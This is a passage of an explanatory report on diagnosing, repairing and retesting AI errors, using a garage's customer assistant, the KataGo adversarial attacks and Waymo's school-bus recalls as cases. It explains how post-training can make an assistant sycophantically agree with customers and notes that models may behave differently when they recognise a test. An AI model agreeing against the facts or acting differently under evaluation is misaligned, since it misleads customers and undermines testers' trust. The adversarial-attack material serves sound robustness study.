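Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated which stage of training such biases come from. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each of which had its own set of fine-tuning data (examples of instructions and good answers). The experiment had three steps:

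1. Fine-tune each pretrained model on its own data and on the other model's data, with three random seeds each. This gives 12 models.
2. Measure 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question and to one with a misleading element. To test for anchoring, for example, the second question first asks whether the model would allocate more than 74% of a budget.
3. Check whether models with the same pretraining have more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

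Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this with a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when groups overlap. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. All three scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

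Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but their measurements suggest that fine-tuning matters too. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of its logic, T5's score went from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after, and OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Neither model showed much bias on this test before fine-tuning, so it may be more accurate to say that pretraining influenced which bias appeared after fine-tuning.

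The experiment also traces the error to a stage of training, but not to specific text. T5 and OLMo differ in design as well as data, and the researchers didn't change the pretraining data. To show that a model copied an error, a researcher would have to find the passages that contain it, remove them and retrain the model. If the error came from those passages, it should become rarer, whereas removing text that teaches the right answer should make it more common.

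The human baseline is especially important here, because an error the model learned from people may be one that most people make. If so, it isn't a basic judgement error, though the garage may still want to fix it.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

Before a language model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. Suppose the tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces them with 310, 87 and 5,204.

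A person can look at the word and count three "r"s. The model has only the three token numbers, so it needs to have learned that token 310 contains one "r", token 87 none and token 5,204 two, and it then has to add those counts.

The model receives "berry" as a token ID, such as 5,204, which doesn't show how the word is spelled. It therefore has to learn the spelling of each token as a separate, arbitrary fact. It can learn some spellings from text that sets words out letter by letter, but people rarely write most words that way. A wrong letter count therefore has two overlapping explanations: the token IDs don't show the letters, and the model has had too little practice at recovering them.

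A tester can start to separate these with a few questions, preferably about less famous words than "strawberry":

- Write the word as "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", so that each letter usually gets its own token. If the model now counts correctly, hidden letters are a likely cause of the error.
- Ask the model to spell the original word. If it spells the word correctly but still miscounts the letters, it has the knowledge and isn't using it.
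- Ask how often "tyre" appears in a list of ten words. If the model gets this wrong too, it may be bad at counting in general.

A researcher could get a clearer answer by training two models on the same text, identical except that one uses ordinary tokens and the other uses a separate token for each letter. If only the second could count letters, the tokens would be the cause of the first model's failure, because both models learned from the same text.

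To measure the effect of practice, the researcher could then give the first model spelling exercises for half of its tokens and test it on the other half. Improvement on the unpractised half would mean the model had already picked up those spellings and needed practice in using them. If only the practised half improved, the model had probably just memorised new spellings.

This cause matters to the garage when customers type number plates or part numbers, because one wrong character can lead the garage to order the wrong part. This cause can't explain the wheel-alignment error, because the assistant doesn't need to know how any word is spelled to avoid that error.

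### Order effects from the network's design

In a language model, attention is the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. Most chat assistants use a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

The mask gives early text an advantage. Suppose a text has three tokens and each one pays equal attention to every token it can see. After one layer of the network, the third token contains equal shares of all three. But the second token now contains a share of the first, so in the next layer the third token takes in the first both directly and through the second. The table shows where the third token's information comes from:

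| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this. As the number of layers *t* grows, the first token's share approaches 100%, and the share of any later token *j* is at most

*C*(1 − (*j* − 1)ε)^*t*

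Here *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1, with ε small enough to keep the bracket positive. The result holds for any text and any weights up to a fixed size, so it doesn't depend on what the training data contained.

The proof covers a simplified network with only attention layers. Real models also have connections that carry each token's own information past the attention step, and most add position signals that can favour nearby text. Wu and colleagues found that such signals partly offset the bias towards early text. The theorem therefore shows how a network's design can produce an order effect, but not how large the effect will be in a product. According to *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026), practical solutions are still an open problem.

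To look for an order effect, the tester can put "Your branch is 200 metres away" before or after "I need a wheel alignment" and see whether the advice changes. A change wouldn't prove that the mask is responsible, because the network could also have learned the effect from the order in which people tend to write information. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to retrain the same network on text with the sentences shuffled, or train a network without the mask on the original text.

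The car-wash question mentions the purpose of the trip before the distance, so a bias towards early text should, if anything, make the right answer more likely. In a product, however, the developer's instructions usually come before anything the customer writes.

### What post-training rewards

Even a mild preference among raters for agreeable or confident answers can become a strong habit in the model. In a common form of training on ratings, a reward pushes the model towards preferred answers and a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. If raters choose one of two answers with probability *q*, fully effective training multiplies the odds of that answer by

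(*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a customer says, "I'll just walk over for my wheel alignment, OK?" The assistant initially agrees 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds increase by a factor of 2.25 and the assistant agrees 20% of the time. With β at 0.1, they increase by a factor of about 58 and it agrees 86% of the time. The numbers are invented and real training is messier, but this shows how post-training can amplify an error that was rare in the pretrained model.

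There is some evidence for such effects. Song and colleagues, citing earlier research, attribute part of the problem to the raters' own biases. Two results described earlier are also consistent with such effects. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues found more plausible but wrong answers in models with more post-training. The models Zhou and colleagues compared often differed in other ways too, so only the GPT-4 result comes close to isolating post-training, and it concerns confidence more than judgement. Scoring that rewards guessing could have a similar effect.

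The garage can use a matched pair of messages to test whether the assistant is too agreeable. Both customers ask for advice about the same wheel alignment, but one writes "I was going to walk" and the other writes "I was going to drive". If the advice follows each customer's plan, the assistant is too agreeable. To find out whether post-training caused this, the developer would have to compare the model before and after that stage, using the same questions and scoring. A stronger test would repeat the post-training with ratings that depend only on whether the advice is right.

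### Is every error a data gap in the end?

Someone could object that all of these errors are data gaps in a wider sense, because suitable data would remove them. Pictures of five-legged dogs might teach a model to count legs, and enough spelling exercises might teach it to count letters. D'Amour and colleagues partly support this view, arguing that underspecified training often happens because the data don't contain enough information to tell the right rule from a shortcut.

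If "suitable" data means whatever data would remove the error, no result could count against the claim. When new examples fail to remove the error, a defender of the claim can always say that they were the wrong examples or that there were too few.

To be testable, the claim would have to predict the following before anyone retrains the model:

- which kind of examples is missing, described precisely enough for someone else to collect them
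- roughly how many the model needs
- that these examples will remove the error on new questions, including ones that look different from the examples
- that the same amount of other text won't remove it
- that the model won't start making the opposite error on matched questions

Results from models trained to point at objects and count them show why the last three predictions matter. The three such models that Vo and colleagues tested averaged 56.4% on the altered animals, compared with 2.1% for the five general models. On the patterned grids, they averaged only 6.2%, compared with 22.4% for the general models. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in many other ways. Still, an explanation that blames a lack of counting practice in the training data should predict both results.

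Even if the predictions came true, missing data might not be the only cause, or the most useful one to name. A driver can keep a punctured tyre usable by pumping it up every morning, but the puncture is still why it goes flat. Coda-Forno and colleagues removed much of the reversal curse by changing which words the model had to predict, without adding any new sentences. Adding sentences might have worked too, so the error had at least two possible repairs.

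Some errors would remain whatever data a model was trained on. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the previous two words to predict the next. Current language models are much less limited, so it is an open question which of their errors are of this kind.

The narrow meaning of "data gap" is more useful to a tester because a claim that uses it can be proved wrong. In this sense, a data gap means that something specific is absent or too rare, and that supplying it will help more than supplying other text. The wider meaning doesn't help anyone choose between collecting examples, changing the tokeniser and changing the ratings.

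The table lists the main sign of each cause and the test that would best confirm it. Several causes can be present at once, so confirming one doesn't rule out the others.

| Cause | Sign | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Errors are more common on rare topics, and the model also fails direct questions | Add or remove the relevant text, retrain, and compare with a control |
| Undetermined training | Models with equal ordinary scores differ on stress tests | Retrain on the same data with several random seeds |
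| Over-represented pattern | The wrong answer is the usual one, and familiar subjects do worst | Replace the familiar subject with an unfamiliar one and keep the task the same |
| Error copied from data | People often make the same mistake in writing | Remove the passages that contain the mistake and retrain |
| Form of the input | The model is right when the same content arrives in another form | Train on the same text with different tokens |
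| Order effect from the design | The answer changes when two facts swap places | Retrain on shuffled text, or without the causal mask |
| Post-training | The error appears or grows after post-training, or the advice follows the customer's opinion | Repeat the post-training with only the ratings changed |

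## Repairing the error, retesting and deciding whether to deploy

The garage's tester now knows that the assistant tells some customers to walk to jobs that need the car, and has some evidence about why. The cause limits which repairs make sense. A company that rents a model can change the model's instructions, the software around it and the tasks it handles, but usually only the developer can change its training.

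| Diagnosis | Repair | New error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Train on the missing kind of example, together with matched cases that have the opposite answer | The assistant tells everyone to bring the car |
| Shortcut | Train on cases in which the shortcut and the right rule disagree | The model learns a different shortcut |
| Post-training rewards agreement | Repeat post-training with ratings that depend on whether the advice is right | The assistant contradicts customers who are right |
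| Tokens hide the letters | Have an ordinary program compare number plates and part numbers | The program rejects unusual but valid plates |
| Knowledge present but unused | Check the advice outside the model before the customer sees it | The check blocks sensible replies |
| Serious error with no reliable repair | Restrict what the assistant may do | Customers wait longer for an answer |

New training examples can remove an error completely or partly, as with the moved coins in CoinRun and the captions with negation. Rewording the instructions takes less work, but it hardly improved selectivity on CORE-100.

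The garage could add a check outside the model, using a list of jobs that need the car. If a reply recommends walking to the garage for one of these jobs, a program replaces the reply with a standard answer. The model still makes the mistake, but the customer doesn't see it. The check fails when a job isn't on the list or the customer describes it in unexpected words.

A restriction is safer when a mistake could kill someone. The garage could, for example, pass every message about brakes to a mechanic.

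### Retesting

If the assistant now passes the questions it used to fail, the repair works on those questions. To find out whether it works more widely, the tester needs three other sets:

- Fresh items from the same failure mode. If the repair used tyres and windscreens, these could ask about exhausts and tow bars, and replace the short distance with another tempting cue, such as a lack of parking.
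- Nearby cases that the repair might damage. These include errands that don't need the car, collecting a car that is already at the garage, and tasks the assistant used to do well, such as arranging a tow.
- A held-back set, which the tester writes before the repair and keeps from everyone working on it. All the wordings of a scenario must go into the same set, or the repair team will have seen most of the test.

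A held-back set becomes less reliable the more a team uses it to choose between repairs. Suppose a team tries 20 repairs that do nothing, so that every version still fails 20% of the time, and tests each on the same 50 held-back questions. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will typically make only about 5 mistakes instead of the expected 10, and the team would think it had halved the error rate. It should use other questions to choose a repair, and test only the chosen version on the held-back set.

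The tester should also compare the old and new versions question by question. If 30 answers out of 200 have changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, the number of right answers has risen by 22, but the 8 new mistakes may include a dangerous one. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the questions should look like real customers' messages.

Finally, the people who found the original failures should spend just as long trying to make the repaired version fail. Researchers working on a Go program have shown why this is necessary.

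### The attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture a group by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and more visits normally make KataGo stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but couldn't see its weights. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

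The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result. The attacker lost its next 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

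When the researchers trained an attacker against the repaired version, it found a different weakness, which was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

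The attacker played Go poorly and lost to amateurs, who don't fall for the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Retesting with only that attacker would have suggested that the error was fixed, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

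Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions with more of this training and tried two other repairs:

1. They repeated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
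2. They changed the architecture. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this led it to misjudge large groups. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The table shows how often the attackers won, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets where the researchers give them.

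| Program | Wins by an earlier attacker | Wins by an attacker trained against this program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before added positions | – | 97% (4,096) |
| Added positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| More added positions, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% (65,536) |
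| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The amount of search differs between rows, so the figures can't be used to rank the repairs. They show that each repaired program beat the old attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version that didn't use a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

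The repairs did help. After the nine rounds, a freshly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Attacks also took more computing to find, although training this attacker still took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

A person sees the different rings as versions of one idea and finds them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned the particular rings in its training games without learning that idea, so adding examples one at a time fixed its play only against those examples. The nine rounds used a far higher share of attack games than KataGo's developer had, and that didn't solve the problem either. The vision transformer result makes the original architecture an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play the way it does, but they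 didn't test this.

Many more examples might still work. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, and suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might also protect against new ones. They also cite a concurrent study in which a network combining the two architectures was more robust but still vulnerable. Since then, nobody seems to have published a defence that withstands newly trained attackers.

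The garage's customers aren't searching for the assistant's weaknesses. A language model also has much broader training than KataGo, so it may generalise better from new examples. But thousands of customers will still phrase their questions in ways the repair team never tried.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged it likely that similar incidents had happened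 before.

Waymo told reporters that the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* Waymo's later filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives a different cause for the incidents that led to the recall. The cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and start moving again.

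These features had been present before without causing the problem. It appeared after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Retesting only the changed part of a system can therefore miss an error in another part that depends on it.

The sequence of events after that was as follows:

- In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that more cars were passing stopped buses, and identified the mechanism. A safety committee approved a software change on 30 October.
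- Waymo installed the change on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars were no longer supposed to put clearing the way above staying still for the bus.
- On 20 November, the Austin school district complained of 19 violations since the start of the school year, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update, but some of those cars may not have received it yet.
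- The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school-run hours. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December, the district had counted a 20th violation.
- On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported no collisions, and linked 12 citations to the mechanism it had identified.

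Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The recall report says Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but it gives no rate for people or cars, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The violations continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, although Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December.

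Human error contributed to one incident from this period. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. This comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't yet give a probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would not have covered the assistant's mistake.

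On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, and it has not yet established their causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

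The update didn't end the violations, and we can't tell from these counts whether it made them rarer. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. To compare the two periods, the regulator would need to know how often the cars met stopped buses in each. It asked Waymo for that number in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

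### Restricting use while a repair is under way

Waymo did restrict its cars after other errors. When some drove into standing water on fast roads, it tightened the weather limits on where they could go and updated their maps while it worked on a repair (NHTSA recall notice, 2026). It also limited freeway driving after problems around construction zones, then began installing new software on 16 June 2026 and returning to freeways on 25 June (Waymo filing with NHTSA, 2026).

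In November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway driving across the US and announced another recall while it was still developing the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Restricting an AI system's use limits harm even if nobody yet understands the cause of the error. Lifting the restriction is a new deployment decision, which needs its own evidence that the repair works.

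### Weighing the decision

The garage can estimate how many errors will take effect in a month by multiplying four numbers:

errors that take effect = conversations × share where the situation arises × failure rate × (1 − share caught)

It then considers how much harm each error would do. In this example, all the figures are invented. The chain has 40,000 conversations a month and has repaired two errors:

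| | Tells a customer to walk when the job needs the car | Tells a customer with failing brakes to drive in |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations where it could happen | 2% (800) | 0.1% (40) |
| Failure rate after the repair | 5% | At most 1% |
| Share that somebody catches in time | 60% | 50% |
| Errors that take effect each month | 16 | At most 0.2 |
| Harm | A wasted journey | A serious crash in 1 case out of 200 |

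The failure rate for brakes is an upper limit, based on the 3/*n* rule and 300 independent tests without a failure. The garage can reasonably accept 16 wasted journeys a month if the assistant helps thousands of other customers. The brake error would cause at most about 0.012 serious crashes a year (0.2 × 12 / 200), or about one every 80 years.

Suppose the developer sells the same assistant to 500 chains of the same size. The failure rate hasn't changed, but the upper limit is now six serious crashes a year. The developer has to find a better repair, run enough tests to show that the true rate is much lower, or restrict the assistant. If a filter sent 95% of the brake questions to a mechanic who always gave safe advice, the upper limit would fall to 0.3 crashes a year.

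The share of errors that somebody catches is often the least certain of these figures. A customer will probably notice on the way out that the car is still in the drive, but may not know that a soft brake pedal is dangerous. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking models' answers often missed the mistakes. The garage could measure this share by showing volunteers a mix of wrong and correct replies and asking what they would do next. It should explain the experiment afterwards so that nobody acts on the bad advice.

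The calculation should also include what would happen without the assistant. Some customers with failing brakes would drive in anyway, and a good assistant might stop them. But averages can hide who bears the risk. Saving many customers ten minutes each doesn't obviously make up for a crash that injures a passer-by.

The garage should write down the highest failure rate it will accept for each error before it sees the retest results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a limit that the assistant has already met. The garage can also choose a limited release, such as starting with two branches or letting the assistant give advice but not make bookings.

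### What to look for in release documents

Developers of leading language models publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests they ran before releasing it. A garage that reads one is looking for evidence about its own suspected errors. An overall score on a public test can't provide this, for the reasons given at the start of the report. More useful evidence would include:

- the failure rate for each failure mode, with the number of independent scenarios behind it
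- results on matched cases
- a human baseline on the same questions
- the harness and instructions used in the test
- which questions the developer held back from training and repair.

If the card leaves these out, the garage can ask the developer, but it should run its own tests in either case.

Reporting that a test took place is different from reporting its results, as the documents about Waymo's cars show. According to the recall report, Waymo installed its update after "successful validation", but the report doesn't give the number of tests or the failure rate. NHTSA asked for the tests, their results, the measures of success and the rules that remote assistants follow. Any buyer could sensibly ask the same questions about a repair.

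### Monitoring after release

Waymo learned of the first known incident of the recalled behaviour from its own monitoring rather than from a citation. The garage can monitor its assistant by reading a random sample of conversations each week. It should also read conversations that ended in a complaint, a cancelled booking or a customer arriving without the car, but estimate how often errors occur from the random sample alone.

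For each kind of error, the garage should record how often the situation arose as well as how often the assistant failed. If wrong advice about wheel alignment rises from four cases a month to eight, the assistant may have got worse, or twice as many customers may have asked about it.

Each confirmed failure can become a new probe. Suppose a garage already has a customer's car, the customer asks whether to walk over with the spare key, and the assistant says to drive the car there. The tester removes personal details, writes a matched version in which the car is still at home, and asks people to check both versions. Some variants go to the repair team and others go into a new held-back set. The tester reruns the whole collection whenever the model, the prompt or the booking software changes.
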